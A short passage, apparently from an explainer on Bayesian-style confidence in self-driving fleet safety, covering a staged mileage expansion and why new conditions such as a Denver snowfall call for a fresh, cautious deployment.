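| Ten times the miles so far | 92.7% |

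Most of this confidence comes from the initial 90%, since an assessor with no prior knowledge could put the chance of repeating a clean record at only about one half. A company that accepts a 1% risk at each stage could increase its total mileage by 29% each time, so going from one million miles to ten million would take about nine stages.

The calculation assumes conditions stay the same from one stage to the next. If a Denver fleet collects its first million miles in a dry autumn, those miles support a prediction about more dry driving. When the first heavy snow falls, the assessor must return to the starting value, which may be lower than 90% for snow. A cautious company would treat snow as a separate deployment, with a few cars and a short first stage, even if the rest of its fleet has driven hundreds of millions of miles.
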